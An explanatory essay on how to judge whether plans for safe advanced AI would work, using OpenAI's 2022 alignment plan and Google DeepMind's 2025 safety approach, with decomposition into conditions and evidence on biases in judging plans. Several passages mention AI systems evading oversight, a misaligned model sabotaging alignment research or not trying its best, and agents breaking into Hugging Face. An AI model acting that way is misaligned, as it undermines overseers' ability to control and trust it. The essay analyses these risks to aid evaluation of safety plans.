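# Judging whether a plan to make AI go well would work: structured adversarial argument and its alternatives

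## What is being asked when a plan for AI is judged

AI companies, nonprofits and private individuals who expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans have published plans for getting through that development without a catastrophe. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recent example. The plans deal with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend, and often with what governments and rival companies should do. Officials, funders, employees and voters have to decide whether a plan deserves their support before anyone has carried it out. Some read the plan and form an impression, while others appoint critics to attack it or ask forecasters for probabilities.

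A plan that OpenAI published in August 2022 makes a useful first case, because four years of its history are now visible.

### OpenAI's 2022 plan and its critics

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) has three parts. The first is to train AI systems with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI already did this with the language models it sold, and people preferred them to a model a hundred times larger that had not been trained this way. But the method needs raters who can tell good work from bad, which they may be unable to do for a large codebase or a scientific paper. The second part is therefore to train models to help people evaluate AI systems' work. In one OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries on average when a model wrote critical comments on them.

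The plan depends mostly on its third part. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would be very difficult. It proposed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can, and to have that system work out how to align its successors. Human researchers would move from producing research to reviewing it, on the assumption that reviewing is substantially easier. The worst of the weaknesses OpenAI acknowledged is that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless someone has aligned it first.

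The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, responded to OpenAI's plan late in 2022. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Rob wrote up the views of two MIRI colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They disagreed with the plan but strongly praised OpenAI for publishing it, reasoning that a written plan puts an organisation's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or that news has overturned one. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too (Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had one). They also challenged readers to write down their own assessments of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published any, to test whether the field could find fatal flaws without MIRI's help.

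Commenters on another copy of the post disliked MIRI's approach and asked why nobody had shown the two companies a draft. Rob answered that a norm of checking first would keep useful criticism from appearing, and he offered to publicise any correction. Another reader asked about MIRI's own plan for solving alignment and was told that it did not currently have one.

Among the assessments that readers wrote, *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan*, posted in December 2022, broke the plan into six things that all had to happen. OpenAI had to:

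1. build models that help with alignment research;
2. use them mainly for that, and slow other research when necessary;
3. find a way to evaluate what the models propose;
4. know when it is safe to move up to a more powerful assistant;
5. use the eventual aligned system to end the period of acute danger;
6. have some idea of what to do with the technology afterwards.

The critic thought OpenAI had adequately addressed only the first item, and had not addressed the last three at all. The critic's firmest prediction, about the second item, was that powerful research assistants would by default mostly do capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. OpenAI at the time had about 100 researchers on capabilities and 30 on alignment. A company that held back risked losing its lead to a less careful one. And staff could always defend a stronger assistant by arguing that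 it would be a better alignment researcher.

A commenter under Rob's post, after about two hours' thought, complained instead that OpenAI had named no observation that would show one of its assumptions to be false, and no procedure for changing course if that happened. The commenter also called the document a meta-plan (first build an AI that makes us smarter, then try the problem again) and doubted that OpenAI's leadership had endorsed it.

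### What became of the plan

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to pursue this approach, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date and aimed to solve, within four years, the problem of steering AI much smarter than people. Leike, who co-wrote the 2022 plan, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in episode *24* (2023) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the resources but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

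The team lasted ten months. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) quoted Leike's parting complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never got the 20%. According to Quartz's summary of Fortune's reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, and one source said the company never made clear whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

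OpenAI kept pursuing the idea after the team ended. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in October 2025 that an intern-level AI research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* recounts. OpenAI met the first target on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff were by then using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every workday of their own. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, still listed an automated researcher that would work with people on alignment as the company's first priority. But he also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring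 well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

The critics did fairly well, though their record is patchier than it looks. OpenAI has delivered the item they objected to least, a useful assistant. Their worry about the balance between alignment and capabilities is consistent with the missing 20%, and with Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement (AI developing better AI) because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. Their main prediction, that assistants would mostly serve capabilities research, is still open because OpenAI gave no breakdown of its AI labour between alignment and capabilities. Evidence from Anthropic, a rival, is only indirect. The evaluation group METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. *Iron Makes Iron*,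 an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that finding along with the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster. Even if AI assistants caused all of the speed-up, that would not show what share of their time went to alignment.

The evidence on slowing down is mixed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, which is more restraint than some critics expected. But when it put new restrictions on work with its Astra model in August, this freed computing power, and in the training work OpenAI analysed, about 85% of that power had gone to other models within a week.

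### What counts as a plan, and whether anyone needs one

A plan is an ordered set of actions, with actors to carry them out, meant to lead from the present to a good outcome. Solving alignment by mid-2027 is a goal, because it specifies the outcome but not the steps. Altman's remark about September 2026 was, as worded, a forecast. Leike's rule that the burden of proof always lies on showing a new system to be aligned is a principle, which limits what any plan may do but doesn't supply one. *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* endorses this rule. By the definition above, OpenAI's 2022 document was a partial plan. It had an actor, actions and a rough order, but it stopped well before the good outcome.

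Some experienced people doubt that a plan in this sense is the right thing to ask for. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, prefers to talk of a playbook. To him, a plan suggests that failure is nearly certain unless several unusual things all go right, as when someone founds a company. He thinks there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it gain little further influence. He therefore favors a set of plays, each of which helps even if it only partly succeeds and the others go badly: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and better information security. This disagreement is as much about the default odds of success as about wording. Separate improvements add up if those odds are decent, but if they are very poor and every step has to succeed, as in the six-step critique of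 OpenAI, doing well on one step helps little without the rest.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different objection. He disputed the common claim that every company's plan is to have AI do its alignment work. He compared using AI as researchers to hiring, and said nobody would describe their safety plan as hiring people. When asked for his own plan for superintelligence, he said it made little sense to have a plan as the AI safety community uses the word. The closest thing he had was to keep forecasting capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. His questioner replied that large projects surely begin with a roadmap, and offered odds of at least ten to one that the Apollo Program, the Manhattan Project and others like them had one early on. Shah said that, in his experience, projects of up to about ten person-years have such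 roadmaps but large, complex ones do not. He added that if a list of core problems and plausible solutions was enough, DeepMind's long paper on its safety approach already qualified. The questioner had not checked the history, and the exchange did not settle the disagreement.

Another participant made what seems the stronger point, that DeepMind's paper describes methods for overseeing advanced AI without estimating how likely they are to fail or saying what the company, or anyone else, should do if they did. Shah answered that plans outside this community rarely contain such estimates, and guessed that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, had no long section on the United Nations becoming deadlocked. The participant agreed, but replied that everyone could see deadlock would lead to a nuclear arms race, whereas nobody knows what the fallback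 is with AI. Shah may well be right that builders do better by adapting as they go, but outsiders who must decide whether to let them proceed still need something to assess. The builders can give them a written policy for adapting that states what the builders will watch, what result would make them change course, who decides, and whether there would be time.

### Three questions inside "would it work?"

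Once there is something to assess, the question of whether it would work divides into three. Adoption is whether the actors would take the plan up. Execution is whether they could carry it out, and sufficiency is whether the outcome would be good if they did. (Feasibility covers adoption and execution together.) The chance that the plan is carried out and ends well is a product:

P(adopted) × P(executed | adopted) × P(good | executed)

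The upright bar means "given", so the middle term is the probability that the actors execute the plan given that they have adopted it.

Suppose a plan is for the leading AI companies to stop training larger models for two years and work on alignment instead. Anna thinks the companies would probably agree, might well cheat, and would probably not learn enough in two years even if they kept their word. Ben thinks they would almost certainly refuse, but that if they did agree, they would mostly comply and two years would be enough.

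| | Adopted | Executed, if adopted | Good, if executed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

Anna and Ben agree on the total of 12% but disagree on both factors, which an argument about the total alone would not have revealed. Anna would put effort into the research programme for those two years, and Ben would put it into persuading the companies. If the companies sign tomorrow, the first factor becomes 1 for both of them, and Anna's total rises to 20% while Ben's rises to 60%.

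The product also leaves out the chance of a good outcome without the plan, which is why Karnofsky's point about default odds matters here. Suppose Anna and Ben both put that chance at 30% if nobody carries out the plan. Carrying it out fully would then raise the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points on Anna's numbers and fifty on Ben's.

Real cases are harder to classify. OpenAI announced a version of its plan, gave it a team and a budget, and then by most accounts withheld the budget. That looks like a failure of execution, but if the commenter who doubted the leadership's endorsement was right, the company never fully adopted the plan. Either way, the episode provides a good deal of evidence about the plan's feasibility and almost none about its sufficiency, since whether automated researchers can align their successors is as open a question as it was in 2022.

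### Why results teach so little

In most fields, people get better at judging plans by seeing how plans turn out. But there are few plans for AI, and each is carried out only once, in conditions that will not recur. Results also take years. OpenAI's automated researcher is due in 2028, six years after the plan, and the alignment of its successors comes later. Organisations revise their plans in the meantime, so the eventual result may be that of a different plan. And some failures would be irrecoverable, leaving nobody able to apply the lesson.

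Even a clear result would be weak evidence about whose judgment to trust. Suppose one judge gives a plan a 10% chance of success, another gives it 40%, and the plan fails. The first judge had put 90% on failure and the second 60%, so the failure favours the first by only three to two. It would take many such cases to show which judge is more reliable, and those cases don't exist.

Partial results do help. Outsiders can check whether a company delivers promised resources or meets an interim target. OpenAI's approach rests on learning from weaker systems what will work on stronger ones. Shah similarly argues that methods must at some point carry over from AI that could not seize power to AI that could, and that this step is much smaller than the one from today's models to superintelligence. He may be right about its size, but somebody still has to judge, before the step is taken, whether the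 methods will carry over.

That leaves three families of judgement. The first is unaided plausibility, where a reader goes through a plan and asks whether it sounds as if it would work. This takes little effort, and nearly everyone starts there. Adversarial argument assigns some people to show how the plan fails and others to defend it. The replies to MIRI's challenge were a loose version, and a checklist of conditions like the six above gives the critics specific points to attack. Forecasting assigns probabilities, preferably to events that will be settled soon enough to score the forecaster. In July 2023 a forecaster could have estimated the probability that OpenAI's new team would receive its 20% on schedule, provided the company had first been persuaded to specify what the 20% meant.

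## How unaided judgements of plausibility go wrong

Most people judge a plan for AI by reading it and noticing how convinced they feel. That feeling depends partly on factors that have little to do with whether the plan would work, such as how well its steps fit together and whether other readers seem persuaded. Psychologists have measured several of these influences, mostly in students but sometimes in doctors, forecasters or engineers. None of the experiments below used a plan for AI, so applying their results to such plans is an inference.

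### Detail that persuades

"A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, since every case of A and B is also a case of A. People often judge it more probable anyway, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well each description fits Linda and then report the fit as a probability.

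Tversky and Kahneman's version for forecasters is closer to a plan, because one event in it helps to cause another. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, so the narrower outcome got more than three times the probability. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to estimate how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second.

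A plan is a long conjunction of this kind. "Governments agree to stop training larger models" sounds doubtful to many readers. "An AI system blacks out a large city, and governments agree to stop training larger models" sounds more plausible, though it has to be less probable. People who write plans usually add such causes in good faith, to show how a step could happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

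Critics led by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replied that much of the effect comes from wording. "Probable" has several everyday meanings, and a student may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Errors become much rarer when the question asks how many people out of a hundred fit each description. Kahneman and one of the critics, Ralph Hertwig, ran experiments together in 2001 but still disagreed about what the results meant. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a review of the dispute, Collins grants that many of the proposed mental shortcuts have weaknesses but is much less sympathetic to the attempt to discredit the findings.

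The wording objection doesn't apply to the Istanbul result. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster there saw only one statement, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But that result comes from a single conference, and the other evidence on experts concerns doctors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, and on average 91% ranked an unlikely symptom below the same symptom combined with a typical one. Training in statistics did help. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error about Linda when they rated the two statements side by side.

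### What is easy to picture

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people often estimate an outcome's probability by how easily they can imagine the situation leading to it. They suspected that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. If so, a plan with ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed, would feel about as safe as a plan with one such step, although the chance that all ten succeed is about 35% if the steps are independent. They also expected people to underrate outcomes that can come about in many different unlikely ways, as the failure of a plan usually can. They presented these ideas as hypotheses and said that research was lacking.

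Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning. Asking some of them to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference, which suggests that imagining the result mattered more than having reasons for it. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on college football, where imagining a good season raised predictions that the team would be invited to a major bowl game but did not raise predictions of its record.

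Later work found the effect only for events people were unsure about. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, had 69 young adults imagine events that might happen to them in the coming month, three times each. For events they had been unsure about, the odds of a higher belief rating were 75% greater after the third imagining than after the first. Belief in events they already considered certain did not change. In a separate experiment with 32 people, repetition had no effect for events that were clearly plausible or clearly implausible.

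This suggests that a vivid account of a treaty's signing won't persuade someone who knows why the treaty would collapse. But most readers have no settled view on many questions about AI plans, such as whether governments could verify a pause in training. A plan's authors are more exposed to the effect than its readers, since they may have pictured its success every day for months. All these participants were students or young adults, and the later experiments concerned their private lives, so we don't know how strongly the effect applies to experts judging policy.

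### Estimates of one's own work

The author of a plan often belongs to the organisation that would carry it out, and so is prone to the planning fallacy, in which people expect their own project to go as planned even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses when they would submit them.

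| Students' forecast | Average days predicted | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. About half of the students took longer than even their worst-case estimate. The estimates were still useful for comparing students, since those who predicted a longer time tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77). Similarly, a laboratory's plan might be right about which stage will be slowest and still give dates that are much too early.

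When Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting, the participants mostly described how the coming work would go and seldom mentioned earlier projects. They blamed past delays on outside causes that they did not expect to recur. The tendency to underestimate finishing times disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction, which is the idea behind reference-class forecasting. Observers who predicted someone else's finishing time made more use of the past, but they overestimated how long the work would take.

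Later studies have found the same underestimation across a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to the review in *Backward planning*. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauls of power-station equipment would take. Large building projects are weaker evidence, because their promoters may deliberately understate costs to win approval. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and cost $102 million instead of $7 million, but the overrun would look the same whether the original estimate was mistaken or deliberately low. A company that wants regulators to let it continue has a similar motive.

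OpenAI delivered its research intern on time but disbanded its four-year alignment team early. A delay in an ordinary project mainly costs money, but OpenAI's plan depends on alignment methods being ready before the systems that need them. The plan fails if capabilities arrive on time while alignment takes 60% longer than predicted, as the theses did.

### Flaws the author can't find

An author can try to correct for optimism by searching the plan for flaws, but the security specialist Bruce Schneier has long argued that finding none proves very little. In *Schneier's Law*, he writes that anyone, from an amateur to the best cryptographer, can design a cipher they can't break themselves, and that it is a mistake to treat this as evidence that nobody else can break it.

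Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke the second version in two days and the third after that. The fourth version survived the full 40 hours the contract allowed. The client was pleased, but Schneier thought he was in a way worse off, because the remaining flaws were harder to see and he now had a written report saying that professionals had failed to break the cipher. Revising a plan after each round of comments can likewise leave it with flaws that are harder to see and a record of reviewers failing to find them.

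Specialists do better than this client, but by less than one might hope. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, the cryptographer Bernstein (2023) followed 69 designs that entered a public contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers. By November 2023, researchers had found that 48% of the designs fell short of the contest's lowest security standard. Of the designs that nobody had broken in the first round, 25% had since failed, as had 36% of those that NIST selected for the second round. Bernstein warns that the true failure rates could be higher, since these include only known failures.

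A failed search for flaws should reassure a reader more if the searcher is good at finding them. Suppose a reader thinks a plan has an 80% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that its author would notice such a flaw 30% of the time. If the author finds nothing, the reader's estimate should fall only to about 74%. If a critic who would notice it 90% of the time finds nothing instead, the estimate should fall to about 29%. A critic's ability to find flaws in ciphers is fairly easy to check, because anyone can verify a break. Critics of AI plans usually produce arguments that the plan's author can dispute for years, so nobody has a comparable record of which critics find real flaws.

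### What groups add

Adding more readers helps only if they share what each of them separately knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best when all the facts were considered. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, 18% of groups did, although the four members together still had all the facts.

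Groups tend to discuss facts that everyone knows, partly because those facts have more chances to come up. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Li Lu and colleagues found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. The pattern appears among professionals as well as students. In 1996, James Larson and colleagues found that hospital teams diagnosing a case brought up shared facts earlier and more often than unshared ones. A panel judging an AI plan may spend an hour discussing the summary everyone has read, while the only member who knows that a chip-tracking scheme would not work never mentions it.

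Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. This is called group polarisation, and it happens partly because most of the new arguments members hear favour the majority's side, and partly because people adjust their views to stay in good standing with the group. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered 63 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, into ten groups, each from a single city, to discuss topics that included an international treaty on global warming. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and members of the same group disagreed less, even in anonymous answers. American appeals judges also vote along more partisan lines when presidents of one party appointed all three judges on a panel. But groups in James Fishkin's deliberative polls,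 which have mixed membership, moderators and balanced briefing papers, have shown no consistent move to the extremes. An AI company's staff, or the readers of a single forum, are more like the Colorado groups than these mixed ones.

Cascades arise when people give their opinions in turn. In an experiment that Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published in 1997, students guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Two thirds of the balls in urn A were one colour, and two thirds of those in urn B were the other. Each student privately saw one ball and then announced a guess. If the first two students say A, the third should say A even after seeing a ball that points to B, because two signals outweigh one. From then on nobody's guess reveals anything about the ball they saw, and a long run of agreement may rest on only two balls. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier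 guesses made one possible.

Later analysis suggests that people copy others less readily than this reasoning implies. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that people tend to stick with their own signal even when the evidence from others is clearly stronger. In 2007, Jonathan Alevy and colleagues found that professional traders from Chicago fell into fewer mistaken cascades than students did.

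Differences in rank make copying worse, because people adopt a senior member's answer more readily. In the 1950s Paul Torrance gave puzzles to American bomber crews. Crews adopted the right answer 94% of the time when the pilot had it, but only 63% of the time when the gunner did. A well-known researcher who comments first on a plan probably has some of the pilot's advantage. MIRI's challenge partly guarded against this by having readers answer before they saw MIRI's own assessment, though people who posted in the same thread could still read one another's answers.

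### Dismissing a plan because it sounds strange

A reader who has learned to distrust a good story may decide to distrust every ambitious plan, but would still be judging plans by how they sound.

People may doubt that a plan would work because they find it hard to picture, which is one effect of the simulation heuristic. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment from the 1980s in which students read about an illness said to be spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the illness made it seem more likely to students given the familiar symptoms and less likely to those given the difficult ones. The difficulty of picturing an inflamed liver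 is no evidence about the risk of infection. Similarly, a reader's difficulty in picturing inspectors inside a rival country's data centres is weak evidence about whether governments could agree to them, particularly if the reader knows little about arms inspections.

Experts also mark down new ideas. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 142 medical researchers to score proposals in a real grant competition, and across 2,130 evaluations, highly novel proposals got lower scores. The study can't show whether this penalty was a mistake, because nobody knows how the rejected research would have turned out. Some penalty would be right if new ideas fail more often, which they may well do.

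The saying "nothing ever happens", a popular online reply to dramatic predictions, is also partly true. If five of every hundred proposals for sweeping change succeeded, someone who always predicted failure would be right 95% of the time but would miss every success. The rule can't help anyone choose between plans, because it gives the same answer for a careful plan and a careless one. People also tend to apply it selectively. A reader who rejects an AI treaty because there has never been one, but expects AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, has accepted one unprecedented event and rejected another without explaining the difference.

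In arms control, people who dismissed a plan as implausible have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. Those who thought the Soviet Union would never accept the Baruch Plan of 1946 were right. In 1981 Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the medium-range missiles the United States planned to put in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. Alexander Haig, his secretary of state, thought it absurd to expect the Soviet Union to agree. Six years later the two countries signed a treaty that abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

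Both proposals sounded unrealistic when they appeared. The difference between them was the bargaining position of the two governments, including a new Soviet leader after 1985 and the American missiles that had reached Europe by then. A reader in 1981 could have asked what would have to change before the Soviet government would agree. Someone who finds an AI plan absurd can similarly name the actor who would refuse or the step that would fail, which gives the plan's defenders a claim they can answer.

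## Stating the conditions a plan depends on

To name the step at which a plan would fail, a reader needs a list of the steps and what has to be true for each to work. Few plans include such a list. Most are in prose, where a large assumption can take up only half a sentence, and a critic has to find it before anyone can argue about it.

### Eight conditions in Google DeepMind's approach

The long Google DeepMind paper that Rohin Shah pointed to, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is good to practise on because it states several of its assumptions. It describes how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

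To guard against people who would misuse such a system, the company tests each model for dangerous capabilities and blocks access to any it finds. It has two defences against a model with the wrong goals. The first is to train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone, a method called amplified oversight. The second is to treat the model as untrusted, limiting its permissions and monitoring what it does.

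Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, thought this the best plan from any leading AI company that he knew of, and reduced it to eight conditions:

1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. When stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to contain them.
3. Google or somebody else can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
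4. Tests bring out a model's dangerous capabilities if it has them.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it can do the work safely without being aligned.
6. Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment when other uses would earn more.
7. An AI good enough to solve alignment is not already an existential threat.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

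Dickens doubts the last of these partly because specifying how an AI ought to behave may require moral progress, and an unaligned AI might not be able to contribute to that. He says the plan fails if any one condition fails, and that he left out many more conditions. He wrote most of the piece soon after the paper appeared and did not check what the company had published since.

### Checking the list against the paper

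Shah and colleagues state the first condition, but in a narrower form. They assume that capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. They make no assumption about how quickly capabilities will advance in calendar time, since they think AI may automate research and make progress much faster. The first condition could therefore hold while the second fails, for example if capabilities rose smoothly with research effort but made several years' worth of progress in a month.

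Their answer is to use AI to speed up safety research as well, so the second condition partly depends on the fifth and sixth, which concern AI doing alignment research. In the near term, they expect AI to help safety and capabilities research about equally, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. They make no prediction about the longer term.

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a company can plan mostly for smooth progress, but he wants at least a rough plan for a sudden jump. If that plan is to press an alarm button, the company should decide beforehand who may press it and what happens next, because there will be little time and a lot of pressure not to press it.

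Shah and colleagues concede a good deal about the third and fourth conditions. One possible threshold is whether a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon that meaningfully increases the harm they could do, and somebody has to decide what "meaningfully" means. Nobody can ethically run the real test, so evaluators use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. A low score may also mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. In one case, researchers raised models' results on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times with methods such as giving them tools and letting them reason step by step. Shah and colleagues consider it an open question how much of this effort is enough.

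The last four conditions fit the paper less well. Shah and colleagues treat automated alignment research as a way to speed up the work, and contrast this with OpenAI, which made it the main goal. Their approach to the next few generations of models could succeed without automating the research. But they expect that if anyone builds superintelligence, AI will probably have replaced human researchers first. Each generation of aligned AI would then have to help align the next, and all four conditions would matter.

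Shah and colleagues are also more pessimistic than Dickens about the fifth condition. Dickens lists three ways to meet it, but they think that only their first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes this handover possible. A misaligned model could sabotage research that people find hard to verify. Even if monitoring stops it from causing severe harm, it may not try its best to align its successor.

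The paper also states some conditions that Dickens left out. AI has to keep developing by roughly the current methods, or the approach would need to be fundamentally reconsidered. Dangerous capabilities have to arise in models that large developers build centrally, because protections on one model achieve little if people can assemble an equally dangerous system from smaller parts. Other companies also have to protect their models, since an attacker can choose the least secure one. The paper doesn't cover governance, which it says is at least as important as the technical work.

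Dickens goes too far in saying that any single failure ruins the plan. If AI progress stalled, one of the paper's assumptions would be false, but there would also be much less danger. If tests missed a dangerous capability, monitoring might still catch someone trying to use it. A list of conditions is more useful if it records what would happen if each one failed.

### What the company has changed

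Google DeepMind has extended this approach since 2025 but has not replaced it. The latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still refers readers to the 2025 paper for protective measures, and adds lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, to catch significant risks earlier. A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

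This helps with the third condition, though the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The second condition is as important as before, because the company may wait until a model reaches a threshold before deciding on specific protections.

In June 2026 the company published a roadmap for its second line of defence. According to *AI agents need to be treated like ‘insider threats’* in The Indian Express, trusted AI systems would read an agent's reasoning and plans and block suspicious actions. The plan therefore also depends on models continuing to reason in a form that others can read, a condition Dickens did not list. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan defended that condition in an essay for the DeepMind Institute in September. According to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026),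 on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, they found a worrying decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to preserve transparency.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also addressed the missing half, governance. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that he proposed an American standards body to which AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous.

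Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, quotes that complaint and also covers the resignation of Alex Turner, one of the 2025 paper's main contributors. By Turner's account, he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything. That dispute is only indirect evidence about the sixth condition, because it had nothing to do with computing power for alignment. But both cases depend on whether the company's leaders will give something up when its safety staff ask them to.

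### Chains and alternatives

Dickens put no probabilities on his conditions. If each has a 0.9 chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. At 0.8 each, it is about 0.17.

However, the conditions are unlikely to be independent. If capabilities grow smoothly, the company will probably have more time to respond, and its tests will less often be out of date. When conditions are positively related like this, the chance that they all hold is higher than the product of their separate chances, though it can never exceed the chance of the least likely condition. For eight conditions at 0.9 each, the joint chance could be as high as 0.9, if they all hold or fail together. It could be as low as 0.2, if no two fail together, because the eight 10% chances of failure then add up to 80%. Two people who agree on all eight numbers could therefore still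 disagree widely about whether the plan would work.

Having alternatives raises a plan's chance of success. If a plan needs only one of three independent routes to succeed, and each has a 0.5 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. But the routes may share a cause of failure. For instance, three methods of supervising AI might all require readable reasoning, which a new type of model might not provide. If a shared cause has a 0.3 chance of defeating all three routes, and each otherwise has an independent 0.5 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.7 × 0.875, or about 0.61. Adding more routes with the same weakness cannot raise it above 0.7.

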